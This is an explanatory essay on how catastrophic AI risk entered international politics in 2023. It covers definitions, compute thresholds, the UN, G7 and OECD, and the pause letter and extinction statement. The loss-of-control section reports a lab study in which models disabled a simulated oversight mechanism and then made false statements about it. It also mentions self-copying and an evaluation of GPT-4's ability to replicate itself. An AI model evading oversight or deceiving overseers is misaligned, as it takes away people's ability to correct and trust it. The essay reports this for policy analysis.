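# How catastrophic AI risk entered international politics in 2023

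## What do frontier and catastrophic risk mean, and who sets the international agenda?

In 2023 governments began to discuss with each other whether the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause a catastrophe. Until then they had mostly dealt with AI as a matter of ethics, economic growth, human rights and weapons. The change began after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Within about a year it had led to a debate in the United Nations Security Council, a code of conduct from the Group of Seven (G7), a US presidential order, and a summit of governments and companies at Bletchley Park in England. Participants often used the same words for different dangers, and the bodies they met in have very different powers.

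### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe and extinction

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential systems such as power, food supply and health care, but definitions differ on how large the harm must be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at roughly several million deaths, or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets it near a tenth of the world's population, which is now about 800 million people. An engineered virus that killed fifty million people and shut ports and hospitals for two years would easily meet the first threshold but fall far short of the second. An estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe therefore means little unless it specifies the scale of harm.

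Existential risk is a narrower term, meaning the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), which counts extinction as one of four classes. In the other three, people survive, but civilisation never recovers or never advances, becomes technologically powerful but irreparably flawed, or does well for a time and then permanently ruins itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a political example, a totalitarian regime that AI makes impossible to remove. Such a regime might rule billions of people and could begin without killing anyone.

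Extinction risk is the chance that humans die out. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves adds that the concern can only be premature extinction, since the physics of the universe makes eventual extinction unavoidable.

Bostrom borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why the line between catastrophe and extinction might matter. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he saw it between the two wars, because the surviving 1% (some 80 million people today) could start again. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length lie ahead. Lowering the risk of losing them by a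 millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) is then worth 100 million lives in expectation.

The calculation depends on two premises that Bostrom states openly: the value of lives adds up, and a life counts the same whenever it occurs, even if it has not yet begun. Many philosophers reject one or the other. But a government does not need a theory of the far future to want to prevent the deaths of eight billion living people, or of fifty million.

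Lawmakers have tended to use these terms more simply. A US law of 23 December 2022, codified in the U.S. Code (2022), defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and threats from "emerging technologies", but it does not mention AI by name. Under that law, a permanent dictatorship is not an existential risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by separating recoverable catastrophe, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction, which cannot be distinguished by death toll alone.

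### Misuse and loss of control

These terms all describe how bad an outcome is, whereas "misuse" and "loss of control" describe how it might come about. The UK government's introduction to the Bletchley meeting, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), made these two risks the focus of the discussion.

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, for instance in a biological or cyber attack. The fear is that a model could give attackers knowledge they lack. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that lets a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon. The paper also cites researchers who set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

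The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than a hundred independent experts helped to write, describes loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Three conditions would have to hold. The systems would need the ability to undermine control, for example by hiding what they do, acting on long plans or copying themselves to other machines. They would need a tendency to use that ability. And people would have to deploy them with enough access to do damage. In one laboratory study that the report describes, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The study shows this behaviour only on a small scale, in an experiment the researchers could stop.

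Experts disagree widely about how likely the full scenario is. Some find human extinction by this route plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Experts also do not always mean the same event. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively hand over control and no machine resists. In the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the test is only whether humans can still reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is a much lower bar than an irreversible escape.

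The two routes can overlap, since a person might instruct a system to evade its overseers, but they call for different precautions. A developer can guard against misuse by restricting who uses a model and training it to refuse dangerous requests, but those measures do little if the danger comes from the model itself.

### What "frontier" meant

Most of the worry in 2023 concerned general-purpose AI models. Unlike a narrow system that does one job, such as recommending videos, a general-purpose model can write a letter, translate it, and then write a computer program to send it. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever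 the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then refines the model for particular uses. Developers don't write the model's abilities in by hand, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they cannot always predict what a new model will do. They find out partly through evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things.

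"Frontier AI" referred to the most advanced of these models, but it had two definitions. The UK government meant highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. Under this definition, a model that was at the frontier in November 2023 no longer counts once better ones arrive, however dangerous it may be. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (a near-synonym for general-purpose model) that *could* have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. This definition fits the purpose of regulation better but is harder to apply, because no one knows in advance which models qualify. They acknowledged that it was too imprecise for a legal text and suggested, as a first approximation, looking at models trained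 with a very large amount of computation.

### Why count computing operations?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week at its rated speed. Ten thousand of these chips would have to run at that speed for a year to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold above which a US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk".

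The number serves as a proxy for capability because of scaling laws. As developers use more compute to train a model, its loss, or error in predicting data, falls in a regular way, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Compute is also practical for officials to use because a company can estimate it before training starts, and the data centre's owner can check it without seeing the model's inner workings. Evaluations measure danger more directly, but they can't be run until there is a model to test.

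Training compute is still only a rough proxy for capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, an ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in late 2023 would take fewer than 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later, below both the European and American thresholds. Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a count of training operations does not include that computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds remain useful for a first screening but cannot be the only basis for regulation. Heim and Koessler had already recommended using them mainly to pick out models for closer inspection, with evaluations helping to decide what the developer must do.

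### Who can do what

An official or a government can put a subject on an international agenda, which obliges others only to listen. States can go further and agree on a statement about it, such as a declaration, communiqué or resolution. A binding obligation requires a decision under a treaty that members have already accepted, a new treaty that they ratify, or a domestic law. News reports in 2023 often did not distinguish between these, but no international body placed a binding obligation on any state or company over catastrophic AI risk that year.

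The UN Secretary-General's role is almost entirely to help set the agenda. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General may bring to the Security Council any matter that he or she thinks may threaten international peace and security. The Secretary-General can also make proposals and convene experts, but has no vote in the Security Council or the General Assembly and cannot give orders to states.

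The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind states. If its fifteen members determine that a threat to peace exists, they can impose measures ranging from the interruption of trade and communications to armed force, and all UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. Such a decision needs nine votes and no objection from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Procedural matters, which in the Council's practice include adopting an agenda, also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed. It is therefore fairly easy to get the Council to discuss AI, but a binding decision on AI would require the consent of both the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models.

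Every UN member state has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, start studies and encourage the development of international law. Its resolutions are only recommendations, except on the UN's own affairs, such as the budget. They can still show how much of the world supports a position, which no smaller group of states can do.

The G7 is a club made up of the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the European Union also takes part. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* notes that the group has no charter or secretariat; the country that holds the yearly presidency sets the agenda, and officials negotiate the text before the leaders meet. Japan held the presidency in 2023 and used it to start the Hiroshima AI Process. G7 agreements are not legally binding, but the German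 Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* notes that many other countries look to the group's decisions because of its members' combined weight. In 2025 those members, which do not include China or India, produced about 45% of the world's output.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy democracies, writes standards and gathers reports on how countries apply them. Its Decisions legally bind every member that did not abstain, while its Recommendations express a political commitment. Its AI Principles of May 2019 are a Recommendation. Such commitments can have effects without legal force, and British government reports drew on the principles for years, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman note in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

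An ad hoc summit has no standing rules, so the host chooses the subject and the guests and writes the first draft of any text. This gives the host a great deal of influence over what other governments discuss, but none over what they do afterwards. For Bletchley Park, the British government limited attendance to around 100 participants and chose the risks of frontier AI as the theme, leaving bias, misinformation and job losses to other forums and to national policy.

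### Chronology

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- **May 2023:** G7 leaders launch the Hiroshima AI Process.
- **May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- **June 2023:** UN Secretary-General António Guterres expresses support for an international AI agency.
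- **July 2023:** The UN Security Council holds its first debate on AI.
- **July 2023:** Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **24 August 2023:** The British government names Bletchley Park as the venue of its AI Safety Summit.
- **26 October 2023:** Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gives a speech on AI risks ahead of the summit.
- **October 2023:** President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
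- **October 2023:** The G7 publishes the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Governments, companies and researchers meet at Bletchley Park.
- **December 2023:** European Union negotiators reach a provisional agreement on the AI Act.

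## Why was catastrophic AI risk absent from international agendas before 2023?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments had already been negotiating texts about AI for more than four years. They had agreed on principles, founded an international partnership and adopted a recommendation on AI ethics through UNESCO. None of these texts presented AI as a possible cause of mass death or human extinction, although the idea was well known. Ritchie and colleagues recall that in 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, that Bostrom explored the danger at length in his book *Superintelligence* the same year, and that Bill Gates wondered why more people were not afraid. Officials in Washington, Brussels and London came across such warnings but mostly decided that the danger did not yet need their attention.

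### What governments agreed between 2019 and 2021

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. An expert group of more than fifty people held four preparatory meetings, the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy drafted the text, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. According to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*, 42 countries signed it, including the United States but not China.

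The preamble lists the signatories' concerns: economic shifts, competition, changes in the labour market, inequality, democracy, human rights, privacy and digital security. The fourth of the five principles comes closest to addressing extreme risk. It says that AI systems should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, and should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". A self-driving car that brakes too late would violate this principle. Read literally, a model that helps someone make a pathogen would too, but the text does not distinguish between the two cases or call for governments to look for the second.

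A few weeks later, on 8 and 9 June 2019, the trade and digital economy ministers of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, met in Tsukuba, Japan, and adopted the OECD's principles. China had not signed the principles in May, but as a G20 member it now supported them. In their statement, the G20 (2019) ministers listed the challenges of AI as labour market transitions, privacy, security, ethical issues, new digital divides and the need to build skills. They condemned terrorists' use of the internet and social media in a separate paragraph that does not mention AI.

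The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) followed in June 2020, with fourteen countries and the European Union as founding members. Its *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The responsible AI group could in principle have taken up catastrophic risk, but the founders did not ask it to. The one urgent task they added was to investigate how AI could help respond to COVID-19.

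UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the organisation's General Conference adopted in November 2021, is much longer and goes further. It calls for people to make the final decision wherever an AI system's effects might be irreversible or involve life and death. It also calls for international standards with measurable, testable levels of safety, and for research on potential safety and security risks. A government worried about catastrophe could have built on those clauses. But the long-term concern it raises is that AI might challenge people's sense of their own experience and agency. The word "existential" does appear in the text, where it describes humanity's need for healthy ecosystems.

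An agreed text includes only what its negotiators accepted, so someone may have raised the subject without it appearing there. Documents from national governments and the European Union show more directly what happened when someone raised it.

### When officials did consider it

In October 2016, the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The council explained that a sufficiently intelligent AI might design a better one, which might design a better one still, until machines were far more intelligent than humans. If these machines controlled many critical systems, people might lose control of their destiny or die out. But the council concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

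The council based its reasoning partly on a forecast that "general" AI, which would match people across the full range of thinking, was at least decades away. It saw a wide gap between general AI and the narrow AI of the day, and it agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts on the timing. A footnote gives a wider range of expert opinion, from 2030, then only fourteen years away, to centuries later. The same footnote includes an example of why officials might distrust bold predictions. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years.

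The council also argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on longer-term ones. This argument is reasonable if there is plenty of time, but weaker if powerful systems may arrive soon, because some precautions are useful only against extreme risks. For example, the 2023 executive order's requirement to report the largest training runs would do little about a biased hiring program or an insecure database.

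People who worked on the danger were nevertheless pleased. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the risks of smarter-than-human AI, had sent the White House a submission, and officials had held a public workshop on safety and control that June. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the outcome "very promising", citing the recommendation to fund research on longer-term capabilities. Hibbard (2016) was less satisfied. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, he objected to the comparison of AI's promise with that of mobile computing. He suspected the officials knew better and had avoided alarming the public, but he was guessing at their motives.

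The European Union came closer to endorsing the concern. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) to write ethics guidelines. The group published a draft on 18 December 2018, almost five years before the Bletchley Park summit. In a short passage on longer-term concerns, it reasoned that the probability of such scenarios might be very low but the harm very high, so Europe should keep them in view and invest in understanding them. One of its examples, a general AI that improves itself without supervision, is a case of loss of control. According to a footnote, such a system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built them in.

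The European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) listed long-term AI risks among its "critical concerns", along with covert AI systems, mass scoring of citizens and autonomous weapons. The experts could not agree on how worrying any of these were, but they singled out the long-term passage as "highly controversial". They asked the public for views and received more than 500 comments by the deadline of 1 February 2019.

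The final guidelines came out that April. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had helped the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, prepare some text for them. Häggström wrote that the final version left out their work. Metzinger complained that the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". In a newspaper commentary, he described the guidelines as "a compromise of which I am not proud", though still the best in the world. He blamed industry, which in his view cultivates ethical debates to delay regulation.

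Both men were on the losing side of the argument. If companies did weaken the text, they weakened it on present dangers as well as long-term risk. According to the law firm Freshfields, in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, an earlier leaked draft had contained "red lines", meaning uses of AI that should not happen on EU territory. By December these had become "critical concerns".

British politicians raised the subject repeatedly, but it did not lead to policy at the time. According to Ritchie and colleagues, a House of Lords committee judged in April 2018 that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Its members wrote that they had discussed superintelligent machines but thought the real risks were far more mundane, and they gave priority to biased algorithms, data protection and the market power of big technology companies. The next year, Prime Minister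 Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots caring for the old or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". He raised extinction as a joke, and no policy followed immediately.

The National AI Strategy of 2021 gave catastrophic risk more attention. Most of it concerned growth and innovation, and its regulatory focus remained on problems such as bias, lack of transparency and disruption to jobs, but a section at the end proposed future work on potentially catastrophic risks. This did not yet change the government's plans for regulation. In a policy paper in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, the government told regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns "rather than hypothetical or low risks". A regulator could easily have read that as an instruction to ignore the risk of extinction.

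The Security Council came close to debating AI in 2021, when China convened an informal "Arria-formula" meeting of Council members on emerging technologies and international peace and security. Such meetings are an easy way to raise a subject because they are outside the Council's formal programme and cannot produce a decision. Two years later, Guterres could still tell the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) that it was the Council's first debate on AI.

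### Technical staff and great-power rivalry

A good explanation has to account for these episodes, in which people encountered the idea and set it aside. It also has to identify something that had changed by mid-2023, when the idea reached the G7, the White House and the Security Council. Two of the usual explanations do neither well.

Governments' lack of technical expertise cannot explain why catastrophic risk was absent from the agenda, because they still lacked that expertise after the risk had reached it. In July 2023, Guterres told the Security Council that there was a "huge skills gap" in governments and security bodies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the same meeting that nobody had standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems.

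A shortage of specialists does not explain 2016 either. The subcommittee that wrote the White House survey drew on twenty federal departments and agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation, and the White House received 161 responses to its request for information. These officials understood the argument for worrying but disagreed about its urgency. The shortage did make governments rely on outsiders for their forecasts. The White House took its timeline from the private sector, and a government that does this has few ways to notice on its own that the consensus is out of date.

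Rivalry between the United States and China looks like a more promising explanation, because it gave both countries a reason not to restrict themselves. Ritchie and colleagues cite an American commission on AI and national security, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which warned in 2021 that the United States was not ready to compete in the AI era. The commission advised caution about regulation and discussed export controls to keep sensitive technology from China. China was not party to the OECD recommendation or among the founding members of GPAI.

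Rivalry between the United States and China helps to explain why governments did not propose binding limits on AI. It explains much less about why they did not mention the danger, since a country gives up nothing by discussing a risk. The two countries had endorsed common AI principles in the G20 in 2019, and China itself raised emerging technologies with members of the Security Council. Both also signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although their rivalry had not eased.

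### Mandates

The institutions that took up AI were mostly responsible for other subjects. A committee on the digital economy handled it at the OECD, and ministers of trade and digital affairs handled it at the G20. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence covers only ethical issues "within UNESCO's mandate", with particular emphasis on education, science, culture and communication. Governments discussed the security side of AI under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2018 and 2019 they agreed on guiding principles for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

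None of these bodies clearly covered catastrophic risks from civilian AI. If a terrorist group used a general-purpose model released by a private company to design a virus, the case would fall outside the talks on autonomous weapons because the model is not a weapon system. A committee on the digital economy would be unlikely to see biological attacks as its responsibility. It would be equally unclear which body should deal with a civilian system that escaped its developer's control.

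The near misses fit this explanation fairly well. Almost all of them happened where people could choose their own subject: a broad White House survey, an expert group with a wide brief on ethics, a parliamentary inquiry, a prime minister's speech. There, officials and experts discussed extreme risk, though they usually played it down. The agreed texts of bodies with narrower responsibilities do not mention it.

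Mandates can't be the whole explanation, because the people who were free to pursue the subject chose not to. Governments can also go around an unsuitable institution. In 2023 Japan used its presidency of the G7, and Britain used its month chairing the Security Council and then organised a summit, while the mandates of the OECD and UNESCO stayed the same. The Lords committee had suggested holding a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to discuss ethical uses of AI. Britain could have created a forum four years earlier, but few people in power then wanted to use one to discuss catastrophic risk.

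### Who spoke for present harms

People whom AI was already harming, or was about to harm, had organisations to speak for them. The OECD's expert group included trade unions, companies and civil society organisations as well as governments and academics. A trade union can speak for workers who may lose their jobs, and a civil rights group can find someone an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan. Extinction would affect everybody, but its possible victims had no such organisation, and in practice only a few philosophers, researchers and small nonprofits spoke for them.

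This helps explain why labour, privacy and discrimination appear in one text after another, but it doesn't explain as well why catastrophic risk reached the agenda in 2023. The groups concerned with present harms remained active that year, and their issues stayed on the agenda. In the July debate, Guterres spoke about bias, discrimination and surveillance before existential risk. But catastrophic risk had gained more powerful advocates. Guterres attributed the warning of existential risks to the creators of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), and it is easier for a Secretary-General to quote them than to quote a small nonprofit.

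### Expert doubt and the missing machine

Politicians who asked experts about extinction before 2023 got contradictory answers. In March 2018 a committee of the European Parliament published four essays under the title *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* In one, Häggström argued that the wrong kind of breakthrough might well be an existential risk to humanity. Another contributor, the computer scientist Peter Bentley, thought superhuman AI would never come, and had told the seminar that led to the report that it was "entirely irrational to even conceive that it will emerge". Häggström replied on his blog that leading AI researchers such as Stuart Russell took the danger seriously, and that surveys showed the field was highly divided. A member of parliament with no training in computer science could hardly tell who was right, and had an easy excuse for doing nothing.

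But experts also disagreed about catastrophic AI risk in 2023, when it reached international agendas, and they still do. Disagreement cannot by itself explain why the subject was absent before then.

The worry also sounded foolish, which probably mattered more. The White House survey linked it with science fiction, and Johnson mentioned a film robot when he raised it at the UN. The evidence that fear of ridicule kept officials quiet is indirect, because they seldom write down that they avoided a subject for that reason. But a subject can quickly become less embarrassing to raise if enough respected people raise it publicly, even when experts remain divided. Leading researchers and company heads had that effect when they signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and they also made it harder to cite private-sector opinion as a reason to wait.

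The simpler reason officials themselves gave for waiting was that no existing system looked remotely capable of causing a catastrophe. The White House described a chasm between narrow and general AI. The European experts urged attention to long-term risk, but first observed that all current AI was specific to one domain and needed skilled people to specify its targets. The Lords thought the fears ran ahead of reality. These judgements, made by different governments and institutions over about two years, were all based on what AI could do at the time.

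ChatGPT undermined that reasoning, because anyone with an internet connection could now watch one system write a poem, explain a contract and correct a computer program. Guterres's statements show the effect. In 2023 he told the Council that he had spoken to the General Assembly six years earlier about AI's impact on sustainable development, work and the social fabric. Now he said generative AI had "shocked and impressed" him, and warned that malicious use of AI could cause death and destruction on an unimaginable scale.

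However, capable AI models cannot have been enough by themselves to put catastrophic risk on international agendas. OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier language model that could already do many different tasks, in 2020, more than a year before UNESCO's member states adopted their recommendation. It had little effect on diplomacy. Developers and researchers knew what GPT-3 could do, but most ministers had never used it. A chatbot that writes good prose also does not look dangerous. Someone still had to explain why a general ability to write and reason might lead to a biological weapon or to a system that nobody could control, and politicians had to find that person credible.

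The evidence therefore best supports a combination of two explanations. Before 2023, governments saw no system that made the danger plausible, and they could dismiss the people who warned of it as speculative or eccentric. Both conditions were present in the near misses, and both changed within about six months of ChatGPT's release, too close together to tell from this history which mattered more. International bodies said even less about the risk because it did not fit clearly within their mandates, it had no powerful sponsor, and the interests behind present harms were better organised.

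## What changed between ChatGPT's release and May 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, so officials could try it for themselves. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) quotes an account of a betting pool at OpenAI in which the highest guess for the number of users in the first week was 100,000. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT reached a million users in as little as five days.

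The Swiss bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023 (Hu 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*). The figure is approximate because UBS relied on a web analytics firm's data. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram took two and a half years, according to ITIF (2023), a technology policy institute in Washington.

The technology was less new. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early in 2022. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its scores to adjust the first. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, turned a program that continues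 text into one that answers questions. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

### GPT-4 and its published risks

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares the two models on exams designed for people. On a simulated American bar exam, which tests whether someone may practise law, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 and GPT-3.5 scored 213. OpenAI put these scores at about the 90th and 10th percentiles of test takers. On a semifinal exam of the USA Biology Olympiad, GPT-4 scored at the 99th percentile or higher and GPT-3.5 at about the 32nd. GPT-4 still did poorly on some tests, solving only 3 of 45 hard programming problems from a practice website.

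GPT-4's bar exam percentile was probably too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis that placed GPT-4 at the 68th percentile among July test takers and the 45th among qualified attorneys. The correction changes how GPT-4 ranks against people but does not affect the 85-point gap between the two models.

OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT, so what looked to the public like a leap within four months partly reflected the company's release schedule. Governments could also see from this that a company might have a much stronger model than any they had tried.

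OpenAI's engineers could forecast some of the progress. Shortly after training began, they predicted GPT-4's final loss with the formula L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c, where C is training compute, a and b are constants they estimated from smaller models, and c is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses. The prediction was very accurate, even though the smaller models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But loss does not measure whether a model can help make a pathogen, and OpenAI acknowledged that certain capabilities remained hard to predict. It also withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety. Officials who wanted to regulate models by training compute therefore could not have learned from the company how much GPT-4 had used.

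OpenAI was more forthcoming about GPT-4's dangers. Its *GPT-4 System Card* described the model's risks, and the company engaged more than fifty outside experts for it, in fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity and law. They found that without safety measures, GPT-4 could give more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities than earlier models could. OpenAI trained it to refuse many such requests, but described the safeguards as "limited" and, in some cases, "brittle".

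The Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit, ran a preliminary test for loss of control, examining whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It concluded that the model probably could not yet do so. OpenAI chose the experts who tested the model, most of whom had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and wrote the account of the testing, so this was hardly an independent inspection. But a leading developer had now thought the danger worth testing for in a commercial product. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits the release with setting a precedent for publishing a model's abilities, limitations and risks together.

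### The pause letter

About a week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to suspend the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, said the pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly.

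During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It cited the OECD's 2019 principle that AI should not pose an unreasonable safety risk as a precedent for its safety standard, though few governments had read that principle as a reason to halt AI development.

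The letter had more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March and 27,565 by 5 May. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories included the economist Daron Acemoglu, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk, and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed, as did Häggström, whose text on long-term risk had dropped out of the European guidelines in 2019. The list includes a few researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but not the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

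Some of the sharpest objections came from people whose research the letter cited. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google. She thought it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, which was a fair complaint because GPT-4's size and training compute were secret. She also thought the letter's priorities served its supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

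Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut argued that AI could already worsen existential threats such as nuclear war by influencing people's decisions, even without approaching human intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention, and that citing a paper did not imply that its authors endorsed the letter. Critics also distrusted the campaign because the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Tegmark said Musk had played no part in drafting the letter.

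No major laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter, but it led a very large number of people to argue about whether AI development should stop, a question that hardly any government had asked.

### Hinton and the one-sentence statement

Later that spring Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) recounts. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and few people had done more to make the technology work. Ritchie and colleagues describe how he and his students at the University of Toronto built an image-recognition system in 2012 that far outperformed its competitors and alerted researchers worldwide to the promise of neural networks. After he spoke out, it was difficult to tell a minister that only people who did not understand machine learning worried about extinction. His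 warning also did not look like marketing, because he was leaving a large AI company.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The center kept the statement short to open up discussion, because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. A professor who worries about extinction may keep quiet if she expects her colleagues to laugh. Once she sees several hundred names in public, she knows that others share her concern and that they know it is shared.

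The new statement's brevity also allowed people who disagreed about almost everything else to sign it. The pause letter had combined a warning, claims about current systems and a specific remedy, and a reader who rejected any of these had a reason not to sign. The head of an AI company could hardly endorse a halt to its most important work while continuing it. The new statement did not mention a halt, or give a probability, a date or a way in which AI might kill everyone. A signatory might have been thinking of an engineered virus or of a machine that escaped control, and might have favoured strict licensing or no new law.

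Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories that day, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft executives, Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. It said the organisers had verified the signatories by email or personal contact, and noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

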